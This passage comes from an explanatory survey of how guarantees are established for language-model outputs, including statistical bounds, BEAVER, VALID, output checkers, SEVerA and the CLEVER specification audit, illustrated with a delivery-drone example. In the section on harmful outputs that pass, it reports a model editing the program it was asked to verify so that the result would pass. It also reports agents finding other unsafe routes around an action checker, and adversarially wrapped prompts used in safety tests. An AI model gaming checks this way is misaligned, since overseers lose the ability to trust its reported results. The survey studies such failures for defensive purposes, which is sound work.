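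The first of the conversion's two steps rewrites attention so that it reads tokens in order. The program keeps a running total of the exponential scores and a running average of the values instead of storing every earlier token. The published formula divides by the total a second time at the end, but leaving out that division gives the right result. More importantly, the program needs the last token's query before it reads the first token. With one layer and no positional information, it could keep a separate running average for each possible last token. This doesn't work in a deeper model, where the query depends on the whole text.

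The second step builds a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank *r*, meaning that every row is a combination of the same *r* rows, an automaton with *r* states reproduces it exactly. If the rank is higher, the method keeps only the *r* strongest patterns, which introduces an error.

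The table becomes far too large with a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Raising the maximum length by one token multiplies the number of rows by 50,000. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth kept them from testing the method on real transformers. Their theory covers a single layer with one attention head, so it provides no test model to compare in size with the others in this section. A constrained domain would shrink the table considerably. A command language with 20 tokens needs only 421 rows for texts of up to two tokens, but it still needs more than three million for texts of up to five.

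### Writing the weights instead of training them

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the problem of finding structure in a trained network by having a language model write the weights. The language model receives a task description and a fixed small architecture, and writes a program that sets every weight without using training data. The resulting network has an explainable structure, so the proof can use it.

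They examined 15 such networks, with between 127 and 194,618 weights, and proved 12 of them exact on every input in a stated domain. Each proof took about a minute or less. One network checks the Luhn checksum, the rule that detects mistyped card numbers. It has 31,298 weights and accepts any string of 16 digits, so it has 10¹⁶ possible inputs. The rule converts each digit to a number from 0 to 9 and adds the results, which gives only 145 possible totals. Strings with the same total have the same effect on the network's hidden layer, so the proof checks only 145 cases and takes a tenth of a second.

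The vision transformers have only about twice as many weights, but α,β-CROWN couldn't verify many of them even around a single image. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody knows a short rule for classifying photographs. But it does show that a network with tens of thousands of weights can be easy to verify over its whole domain if its structure is known.

The proofs also apply to the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. If a neuron's inputs and weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds total at most 2²⁴, then float32 represents every intermediate sum exactly. The order of addition therefore doesn't affect the result, and the switch described earlier can't occur. The same argument works for fractions whose denominators are powers of two, but it fails if the machine uses a less precise format, as many AI accelerators do by default.

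A written network can still be wrong. The one that computes the day of the week originally had a 4 where it needed a 5, so every answer was off by one day, and the proof succeeded only after the researchers corrected it. The networks can also give wrong answers without warning outside their domains. The one that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 but returns 4,096 for anything longer.

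In a further test, Claude Opus 5.5 received 30 new specifications for check digits, routing tables, calendars and tax schedules. The researchers proved 25 of its first attempts exact. The other five, all tax schedules, stayed within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole-dollar amount tested. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30. The prompt included an example that hinted at a suitable construction.

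Each of these tasks follows a rule that an ordinary program can express. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that the program is simpler than the network for a stand-alone rule. They see a use for written networks where the hardware runs only networks, or where a larger model combines exact and learned parts. The drone's altitude limit could be an exact part, but the part that works out which clinic the operator means would still have to be learned.

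## What can be guaranteed about generated text in terms of probability?

Plain sampling rules out any proof that the drone's model never names the wrong destination, but a team can still try to show that wrong destinations are rare. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of receiving the prompt *x*, let *M*(*r*|*x*) be the probability that the model answers *x* with the reply *r*, and let *B*(*x*, *r*) be 1 if that reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

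*p* = Σₓ *D*(*x*) Σᵣ *M*(*r*|*x*) *B*(*x*, *r*).

A probabilistic guarantee is a proof or a statistical argument that *p*, the probability that the output violates the specification, is at most some small number. It applies to prompts drawn from a distribution *D* rather than to every input. Some methods fix a single prompt instead, which removes the sum over prompts from *p*. The model's output distribution *M* depends on the temperature and on any rule that discards unlikely tokens, so a bound for one setting may not hold for another.

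### A thousand trials without a failure

The simplest method is to draw *n* prompts from *D*, run the model once on each and count the failures. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 trials, this chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If the true failure probability were above 0.3%, 1,000 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% a 95% upper bound. In general, the bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a billion needs about three billion trials, which would take 35 days at a thousand trials a second.

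The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) extends this to runs that contain failures. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper bound to 0.47%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses the two-sided version, which divides the 5% error probability between a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound for 1,000 trials without a failure is then 0.37%.

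This method works for a model of any size, because the formula contains only the numbers of trials and failures. But the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, and selective reporting can undermine that guarantee. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model, each of which fails 0.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of them completes 1,000 trials without a failure is 64%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will trust it too much.

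### Writing the prompt distribution as a program

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining *D*. The programmer lists the items that can appear in a prompt and the links between them. The program then picks some of these items at random, with stated weights, and inserts them into a template. Every trial starts from the same state, which keeps the trials independent. Any outside tool must also have no memory of earlier trials and not change during the test. An online judge that its supplier updated halfway through the test would break this rule.

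Lumos has been used to test two vision-language models, which take an image and a question, on scenes from a driving simulator. In one test, the road was always clear and the question was "Is a right turn possible?" Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly in about 83% of 200 scenes in clear weather (95% interval 78% to 88%) and 6% of 200 scenes in heavy rain (95% interval 3% to 10%).

The method needs only 200 trials to show clearly that a model is bad, but it would need far more to show that a model is safe enough to drive. The right-turn test is also one-sided, since a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In the braking test, where the right answer depends on whether there is a barrier ahead, the interval for Llava-1.5-7B in clear weather was 19% to 30%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

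### Adding up probabilities instead of sampling

Sampling discards information, because the model computes the probability of every possible next token and the tester sees only the token that was drawn. Suppose the drone's model has written a whole command except for the altitude, which is the last token. It gives "80" a probability of 0.90, "90" a probability of 0.07 and "120" a probability of 0.02, which leaves 0.01 for everything else. The limit is 100 metres, so the first two are acceptable and "120" is not. We therefore know, without drawing any samples, that the probability of an acceptable command is between 0.97 and 0.98.

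*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole replies. Its program keeps a tree of partial texts and at each step takes the most probable text it has not yet settled. It runs the model once on an unfinished text and adds a branch for every possible next token, and it passes a complete text to a checker. The total probability of the accepted replies is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable reply, and one minus the total for the rejected replies is an upper bound. Both bounds are correct no matter when the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method can settle every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

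This approach suits short, predictable outputs. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 at each of forty steps, the most probable command has 67% of the total probability, and the bounds start to narrow after forty runs of the model. In a 200-token essay where the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each step, the sequence of those tokens has a probability below one in a billion. The program may then have to examine an enormous number of replies before the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

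Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. They call a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable reply is below a chosen threshold. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with fewer runs of the model. The models are much larger than bound propagation can handle, but each proof covers only one prompt.

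Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree, but only for harmful replies. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt, average the model's internal vectors for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The search then prioritizes partial texts whose vectors point in the resulting direction. Whenever it reaches a harmful text, it adds that text's probability to a running total. The total is always a lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the search direction is poor, because the counted texts are distinct and the model can produce all of them.

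With about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies to the test prompts, which asked for dangerous or criminal information. The 95% upper bounds on the probability of a harmful reply were still between 4% and 28%, because 1,000 tokens allow only about a dozen to a hundred replies. The tree search found harmful replies in nearly every setting. At a temperature of 1, with only the ten most probable tokens allowed at each step, the lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 on one prompt and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3.2 3B on a similar one. The Phi-4 figure has little practical importance on its own, but the Llama figure means at least one harmful reply in about 2.4 million, which matters for a widely used model. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

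*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses an older technique from formal methods. PCTL is a temporal logic that can express the probability that a system ever reaches a certain kind of state. The paper's tool, LLMCHECKER, treats each partial text as a state. To limit the number of states, it keeps only the most probable next tokens, until they reach a chosen share of the probability or a maximum number. It puts everything else into a "rest" state that it doesn't explore.

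The tool started from "The player won because" and examined the next five tokens from Mistral-7B. At each step it kept up to 15 tokens, or fewer if they reached 80% of the probability. This produced 255,085 states and took about 13 hours. The probability that the text would lean towards male terms was 3.65%, which is exact for the truncated process but a lower bound for the real model. Keeping 80% at each of five steps can leave as little as 33% of the total probability, and the limit of 15 tokens can reduce it further. For Gemma-7B, the probability was zero for both male and female terms, but Gross and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful output, so it isn't evidence that the model is unbiased.

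### From single prompts to a distribution

A tester can draw prompts at random from a distribution and compute BEAVER's bounds for each. The averages of the lower and upper bounds, widened by a margin for sampling error, then apply to the whole distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues did this in ten tests, each using 50 randomly drawn prompts designed to extract private email addresses. For Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of keeping the addresses private averaged 52% and 76%, so the model revealed them at least 24% of the time.

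When they instead drew one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the default settings don't cover all the replies the model could generate, while BEAVER works with the unmodified probabilities. For a hosted service with fixed settings, the higher figures may be the relevant ones. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the settings, so the lower figures are safer to use for an openly released model.

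### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want a bound that holds even when an attacker writes the prompt. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable model *L* with a small guide model *G*, which they train only on text from the intended domain. *L* proposes a reply *r* with *N* tokens, and the system returns it only if

*L*(*r*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ *G*(*r*),

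where *k* sets how strict the test is. Otherwise *L* tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer.

The system never returns a reply *r* that fails the test. If *r* passes, each attempt produces it with probability *L*(*r*|*x*), which is at most 2ᵏᴺ *G*(*r*). Over *T* attempts, the probability of returning *r* is therefore at most *T* × 2ᵏᴺ *G*(*r*). This bound holds for every prompt *x* because *G* does not take the prompt as input.

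For medical questions, *L* was Llama-3-8B and *G* had 184 million parameters. With one attempt per request, the system could guarantee a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ for each off-topic reply in a test set, while wrongly rejecting 15% of good medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%.

The bound applies to each off-topic reply separately, and there are very many such replies. Emde and colleagues also define a total bound, but they consider it intractable because nobody can list all the forbidden texts. For a service that gets ten requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one off-topic reply a year, they recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. This is about right for one particular reply, but for a list of 10,000 possible replies, the limits add up to 10⁻⁵ per request, which would allow about 3,000 off-topic replies a year.

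The guide model also doesn't measure whether a reply fits the question. "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax adviser to someone who asks when a report is due, but the system might also accept it as an answer to "How often should I shower?"

### An abstract model without a proof

Zheng and colleagues describe another approach, LUNA, which Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo presented at the Shonan seminar. LUNA records a language model's internal vectors as it runs, compresses them to fewer dimensions and divides the resulting space into regions. It then builds a small probabilistic model whose states are those regions. Researchers can label the regions, for example as places where the language model tends to give false answers, and use the labels to look for abnormal behaviour.

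An existing model checker could prove properties of such a small model, but those properties might not hold for the language model. Suppose one region contains two internal states of the drone's model, which always names the right clinic from state A and the school from state B. If 99% of the recorded visits were to A, the small model gives the region a 1% chance of failure, but an operator whose phrasing always leads to B would get the school every time. To rule this out, someone would have to prove that all the states in a region behave alike, or bound the difference between them. The construction Zheng and colleagues describe has no such step. LLMCHECKER avoids this problem because its states are actual texts with the language model's own probabilities.

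The table compares the methods that do give a bound.

| Work | What the bound covers | Model | Budget | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Correct answers about right turns in simulated heavy rain | Qwen2-VL-7B | 200 scenes | 3% to 10%, with 95% confidence | Independent scenes and a reliable judge |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | An acceptable reply to one prompt | Five models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | Fewer runs than sampling | Up to 7.6 times as many prompts proved risky | A checker that always gives the same verdict |
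| Nazeri and colleagues | A harmful reply to one prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | About 1,000 tokens | At least 4 × 10⁻⁷ | A list of keywords defines harm |
| Gross and colleagues | A male-leaning continuation of one phrase | Mistral-7B | 255,085 states | 3.65% | Unlikely tokens don't matter |
| Emde and colleagues | Any one listed off-topic reply, for every prompt | Llama-3-8B with a guide model | One attempt per request | At most 10⁻⁵ | The listed replies represent the rest |

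### The prompts, the judge and the attacker

Even a correct calculation can mislead if the prompts in use differ from those in the test. Suppose 1,000 clean trials give the drone a bound of 0.3%, and no request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure probability in use is then at most 3%. If operators start making requests that the test distribution left out, the trials no longer provide a bound. Lumos makes the distribution easier to inspect by expressing it as a program that other people can read, but they still have to decide whether it resembles actual use.

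The judge is a separate source of error. A test bounds only the failures that the judge detects. If it detects half of them at random, the true bound is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it misses one type of failure entirely, no number of trials will reveal it. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, establishing a bound below 0.1% is practically impossible.

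In one rainy scene, Qwen2-VL answered that a right turn was not advisable because visibility was poor. The judge counted this as a failure because the expected answer was "yes". Chaudhary and colleagues describe the model's results in rain as a critical safety risk, but declining to turn in heavy rain may well be the safer error. They acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy and treat better judges as a separate research problem. Nazeri and colleagues' keyword list has a similar weakness, since it would flag a reply that mentioned a listed word only in a warning.

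A constrained domain makes the judge much more reliable. The drone's testers can choose a destination first, generate a request for it, and judge the model's command by simply comparing it with that destination. This comparison would catch even a confusion between Mill Road and Mill Lane.

An attacker doesn't draw prompts from *D*. If one prompt in a million always causes a failure, the average failure probability may be one in a million, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time. Testers can include hostile prompts in the distribution, as Wadhwa and colleagues did by wrapping requests in adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of those contexts were risky for every model and task they tested. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but a low figure would not have shown that the models were safe, because a new attack could lie outside the distribution. Of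 the methods in the table, only VALID gives a bound for every prompt, and it bounds something much narrower than failure.

### Does this count as formal verification?

Wadhwa and colleagues say that bounding a probability counts as formal verification. BEAVER has a precise specification and a proof that its bounds are correct, and they argue that every verifier's guarantee is relative to its specification. Their view has precedent in formal methods, where researchers have checked probabilistic properties with PCTL since the 1990s. Chaudhary and colleagues go further and claim that statistical certification provides the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own use of BEAVER, whose bounds for a single prompt involve no sampling error.

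The argument against the name is that a sampling test examines only some of the cases in the specification and can give a different result when repeated. In his talk at the Shonan seminar, Ma contrasted the proofs and counterexamples that formal methods typically provide for ordinary software with the statistical analysis that foundation models require. He thought these models would need new theories of formal methods.

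Distinguishing two uses of probability largely resolves the disagreement. Probability can be part of the property being proved, as in "the chance of an acceptable command is at least 97%". A proof of that statement is formal verification in the ordinary sense if it also accounts for rounding. BEAVER and VALID both aim to provide such proofs. Probability can also describe the evidence, as in "we are 95% confident", in which case the result comes from testing, however rigorous the statistics.

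A team could compute BEAVER's bounds for each of the drone's 12,000 fixed requests and weight them by how often operators make each request. The result would need no confidence level. If each request could contain two misheard words, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so the team would have to sample them, and the guarantee would again be statistical.

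## Can each output be verified instead of the model?

If a short program accepts or rejects each command the model proposes before the drone's autopilot receives it, the drone's operators don't need to know how often the model is wrong. A bad command does no harm if the program checks for that kind of error. It only causes a delay, because the model has to try again or the system has to decline the request.

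This works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose the model claims that its route to the clinic is the shortest one allowed. A checker that had only the route would have to search for a better one. But the model can also supply a certificate, which here is a number *d*(*p*) for every point *p* on the map, with *d*(base) = 0 and

*d*(*q*) ≤ *d*(*p*) + length(*p*, *q*)

for every permitted leg from *p* to *q*. Adding up these inequalities along any route from the base shows that no route to the clinic is shorter than *d*(clinic). If the proposed route has exactly that length, it is the shortest. The checker makes one comparison per leg, and it doesn't matter how the model found the numbers.

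George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. The supplier attaches a proof that the program is safe to run, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Translation validation, which CompCert uses for processor registers, dates from the same decade. In current systems, the untrusted supplier is often a language model.

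### What has to be trusted

The model is not part of the trusted base, and neither is the software that searches for an answer. These parts are:

| Trusted part | An error that would break the guarantee |
|---|---|
| The specification | The no-fly list omits a helipad. |
| The data the checker reads | The map is out of date. |
| The translation into the checker's language | The formal copy of a program behaves differently from the program itself. |
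| Axioms and assumed properties of library functions | A false assumption makes a false theorem provable. |
| The checker | It accepts an invalid proof. |
| The path from the checker to the machine | A command reaches the autopilot unchecked, or changes after the check. |
| The compiler, runtime and hardware | The machine runs something other than what the checker accepted. |

The size of the checker varies a lot. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares two kinds of verifier. With Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, an automated solver decides whether an annotated program meets its specification. In Lean, a small kernel checks a written proof. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, but nobody can recheck a Verus verdict outside Verus. A Verus user therefore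 has to trust the solver as well.

### Constrained decoding guarantees only the form

Grammar-constrained decoding applies the check while the model generates its output. Before the model samples each token, a program sets the probability of every token that can't continue a valid text to zero and rescales the others. A grammar for the drone could list the 300 destinations and the altitudes below 100 metres, so every finished command would be well formed. This avoids the problem that plain sampling gives every string, including invalid ones, a positive probability.

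The grammar can't tell whether the destination is the one the operator wanted, and it can even make a wrong destination more likely. Suppose the model isn't sure whether it heard "St Anne's" or "Mill Lane", and gives "St" a probability of 0.6 and "Mill" 0.4. After "St" it would write "Anne's" with a probability of 0.99 and "Mark's" with 0.01. But St Anne's is not on the map, so the grammar forbids it, and "Mark's" rises to 1. The drone then goes to St Mark's 60% of the time. If the system instead drew whole commands and discarded the invalid ones, it would choose St Mark's with a probability of only

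0.006 / (0.006 + 0.4) ≈ 1.5%.

The grammar should therefore include a way to decline a request.

Partly because of this distortion, *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks finished outputs instead. The paper tests Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on word problems whose answers are formulas. Without constraints, 10.6% of the model's formulas were invalid and 38.3% of its answers were correct. CRANE, a constrained decoder that leaves the model room to reason before it answers, reduced the invalid share to 2.1% and raised accuracy to 44.7%. CRANE only ensures that each partial formula could still become valid, so some formulas may never be finished. Checking finished formulas left none invalid and raised accuracy to 53.2%, but the test had fewer than 50 problems, so the gain over CRANE is about four problems.

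### An overflow in translated code

A proof about code can cover what the code does as well as its form. Suppose a model has to translate a Python function into Rust. The function reverses the digits of a whole number *x* and returns 0 if the result is above 2,147,483,647, the largest value that a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The translation has to handle every *x* from 0 to that same limit.

```
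r = 0
while x > 0:
    r = 10*r + x % 10
    x = x // 10
return r if r <= 2147483647 else 0
```

A line-by-line translation that uses 32-bit integers looks right, and it gives the right answer for every number of up to nine digits. Python's integers have no upper limit, but Rust's 32-bit integers wrap around by default in optimised builds. For *x* = 1,000,000,003, the reversed number is 3,000,000,001, so the Python function returns 0. The Rust version computes 3,000,000,001 − 2³² = −1,294,967,295, which passes the test in the last line.

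A verifier can try to prove the two versions equivalent by showing that they hold the same *r* and *x* after every pass through the loop. Both start with *r* = 0. If they agree before a pass and the last digit of *x* is *d*, Python computes 10*r* + *d*, and Rust gets the same number only if 10*r* + *d* ≤ 2,147,483,647. Nothing in the program guarantees this, so the proof fails. A solver can then search for an input that breaks the condition, such as 1,000,000,003.

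The model might respond by changing the Rust code to return 0 whenever *r* is negative. That fixes this counterexample, but the check still fails on 1,000,000,009, whose reversal, 9,000,000,001, wraps around twice to the positive number 410,065,409. A correct translation compares *r* with (2,147,483,647 − *d*)/10, rounded down, before it multiplies, and returns 0 if *r* is larger. The two versions then agree on all 2³¹ inputs. They match for as long as the Rust loop runs, and if it stops early, Python's *r* is about to pass the limit and can't shrink afterwards, so Python also returns 0.

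Random tests over the whole range would also have exposed the first mistake quickly. Most ten-digit inputs trigger it, but a few typical examples like 123 would not have.

Serbanuta and colleagues tested their tool on a public benchmark that includes a Rust version of this function, extended to negative numbers. The tool translates Rust into Lean and turns every overflow into an explicit failure, so a proof must show that none occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 proved the function correct in about two minutes and three submissions, with about 150 lines of Lean. It found the invariant the proof depends on, namely that continuing from the current *r* and *x* always leads to the expected answer.

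### How often AI-written proofs succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether off-the-shelf models could write code for each one, along with a proof that the code meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

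*VeriContest* (2026) uses programming-contest problems in Rust. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, a correct specification for 57.2%, and a proof for 13.8% when given the specification and code. It did all three for 6.8% of the problems. If the three steps were independent, the rate would be 7.7%, so the failure rates of the separate steps account for most of the drop.

Serbanuta and colleagues' tool turned the benchmark's 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and by October they had proofs for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The rise from GPT-5.5's 13.8% to 100% is not all due to better models, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt without feedback, while Opus 5.5 had tools, worked examples and up to 40 submissions per theorem. Opus 5.5 also wrote Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the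 longest published proofs, solving 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts.

However, models have also improved. With the same tools, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of ten sampled theorems, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

Serbanuta and colleagues developed the verifier and use it on customers' code, so they have an interest in the result. The Lean kernel makes the proofs hard to doubt, but the evidence for the steps before the proof is weaker. The translated programs agreed with the Rust originals on all 19,555 test cases, which covered 105 of the problems. For 27 problems, the code or part of the specification had to change before the tool could translate it. The benchmark's test suites confirmed 658 of the restated specifications, and the rest relied on reviews. The problems are also short, came with expert specifications, and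 had public Verus proofs.

A team using this approach needs to know how many attempts to expect. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models the work as four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and solving the resulting formulas. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ, or eight when δ is one half. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula, but they drew random numbers from the same probability model, so they confirm the arithmetic without providing evidence about how language models behave. If the statement to be proved is false, δ is zero and more attempts will not help.

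### Checking a plan before it starts

Plans are harder to check than code because they involve the world outside the computer. A checker needs a model of what each action does. It computes the predicted state after every step and evaluates the rules on the resulting sequence. Two rules for the drone might be

¬*r* U *c* and G(*b* ≥ 15),

where *r* means "the drone releases the parcel", *c* means "the clinic has confirmed that someone is there", and *b* is the battery charge in percent. Suppose the plan is to fly to the clinic, wait for confirmation, release the parcel and fly home, with predicted charges of 60, 60, 59 and 19. It passes both rules. If the model adds a stop that would lower the final charge to 12, the checker rejects the plan.

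Because a plan is finite, "eventually" means "before the plan ends", so a plan that never brings the drone back violates the rule "the drone eventually returns to base". Checking one finite plan against such rules is quick. But the result depends on the predictions, and an unexpected headwind could drain the battery on an approved flight. Keeping the drone safe after take-off requires monitoring and controlling the physical system.

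Writing the rules and the model of the actions is the harder part. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Many of the others were grammatical, so a planner could accept them and solve the wrong problem. In a constrained domain, engineers can avoid much of this kind of error by writing and reviewing the action model once and letting the language model propose only the plans.

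### Policies for agents that use tools

An agent that looks up records and issues refunds often can't plan every step in advance, because its next step depends on what the customer says or what the database returns. A checker can instead examine each proposed action together with the record of earlier ones. For example, it could block a refund unless the agent has already confirmed the customer's identity and the order's eligibility.

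Agents may complete very little useful work if a checker only blocks their unsafe actions. In one study covered by the survey from Dantas and colleagues, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. Only one study has measured it, and they give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

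SEVerA tries to avoid this loss by designing the agent around the rules. A planning model writes the agent as a Dafny program in which every call to a language model or other neural network has a contract. The contract consists of a precondition Φ on the inputs and a postcondition Ψ on the output, and Ψ must be something a program can evaluate for any particular output. Each call then works as follows:

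1. The model generates an output.
2. If the output satisfies Ψ, the call returns it.
3. Otherwise the model tries again, with a message that lists the conditions it broke.
4. After five failures, the call returns the result of a simple fallback program, which Dafny has already proved to satisfy Ψ.

Every returned output has either passed the check or come from the fallback. If *g*_θ is the whole call and θ stands for the model's parameters, it follows that

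for all θ and all *x*, Φ(*x*) implies Ψ(*x*, *g*_θ(*x*)).

A guarantee based on verifying each output doesn't depend on what the model has learned. It is therefore much easier to prove than a guarantee about the model's weights, and developers can retrain the model without redoing the proof.

One of Banerjee and colleagues' examples shows how such contracts combine. The task is to find a formula that fits noisy data and is provably at least *x*^0.8 for *x* from 0 to 1 and at least √*x* for larger *x*. The program returns *a* · *x*^*d*, where small neural networks choose *a* and *d*. The contracts keep *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fallback moves any other value to the nearest end of its range. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *x*^*d* ≥ *x*^0.8 because *d* ≤ 0.8. When *x* is at least 1, *x*^*d* ≥ √*x* because *d* ≥ 0.5. Multiplying by *a* can't lower either value because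 *a* ≥ 1, so the requirement holds whatever the networks' weights are. Training found *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23*x*).

For customer service, SEVerA used the τ²-bench test with Qwen3-8B as the model. SEVerA uses the same rule checker as Agent-C, an earlier, hand-designed agent.

| Domain | System | Tasks completed | Conversations that broke a rule | Seconds per task |
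|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 147 |
| Retail | Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 235 |
| Retail | SEVerA without the rules | 49.4% | 10.3% | 238 |
| Retail | SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 212 |
| Airline | Model alone | 13.2% | 68.4% | 185 |
| Airline | Agent-C | 39.4% | 0% | 273 |
| Airline | SEVerA without the rules | 44.7% | 25.5% | 268 |
| Airline | SEVerA | 52.6% | 0% | 241 |

The rules raised the completion rate here, which is the opposite of the verifier tax. The planner could see the rules when it designed the agent, and each rejection came with a reason. In a separate test on Dafny programs, removing the reasons lowered the success rate from 97.0% to 88.8%. But SEVerA took 45% longer than the model alone in the retail domain and 30% longer in the airline domain, and the fallback supplied the final output in 15.6% and 21.6% of cases, respectively. Nearly half of the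 tasks failed even though no rule was broken. The airline test had at most 40 conversations, so SEVerA's lead over Agent-C there amounts to about five tasks.

Although SEVerA's guarantee applies for all θ, its trusted base still includes the assumptions that its library functions behave as described, that its axioms are true, and that Dafny correctly translates the finished agent into Python.

### Useless and harmful outputs that pass

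The main objection to output checking is that an output can satisfy a weak specification and still be useless or harmful. For example, when SEVerA's task is to annotate a Dafny program so that it verifies, its fallback returns the program unchanged. This always satisfies the contract, but on one benchmark only 5.1% of the unchanged programs verified.

The same task shows the harm in requiring only that the result verifies, because a model can then succeed by editing the program it was supposed to verify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a program that verified in 76.8% of cases, but it was still the original program in only 73.7%. Banerjee and colleagues prevented this by adding a rule that compares the output with the original program and allows only added annotations.

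Expert specifications can be wrong too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited it with three AI agents and found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The agents had nevertheless written valid proofs that programs met many of these specifications, so the proofs established the wrong property. Claude Opus 4.6 alone wrote 34 of these proofs.

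A common mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might be "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy this for an empty list. The correct version is "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element".

CLEVER also requires the AI system to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the reference. This should catch misreadings, but the benchmark counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Two specifications that no program can satisfy are therefore equivalent, however much they differ. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring an example program that provably meets each specification, which would rule out these cases.

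Testing the specification also helps. VeriContest has suites of correct outputs that a specification must accept and altered outputs that it must reject. Such tests can miss many errors, however, and an earlier study that used automated tests flagged only 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries. In the audit, comparing independently written specifications exposed most of the errors, while trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half. But comparison raises false alarms when a description is ambiguous. In 13 entries, the agents' specifications differed from a sound reference because both readings were defensible. Zheng and colleagues add that engineers should trace each generated specification back to a requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour.

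The drone's operators could write a list of good and bad commands and confirm that the checker accepts only the good ones. The bad commands should include one that leaves the drone on its pad, since a specification that mentions only no-fly zones would accept it. None of this would catch a confusion between Mill Road and Mill Lane, so the system has to check with the operator, for example by reading the destination back and waiting for a yes.

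## How do guarantees about components combine in a physical system?

The drone's checker examines a flight command before take-off, but somebody may be standing in the clinic's yard when the drone arrives. To land safely, the drone needs a camera, a model that finds people in the images, a planner and motors. Each of these can work as its makers intended and the drone can still land on someone, for example if the model outputs distances in feet and the planner treats them as metres. Engineers try to prevent this by giving each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs.

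### A contract at each boundary

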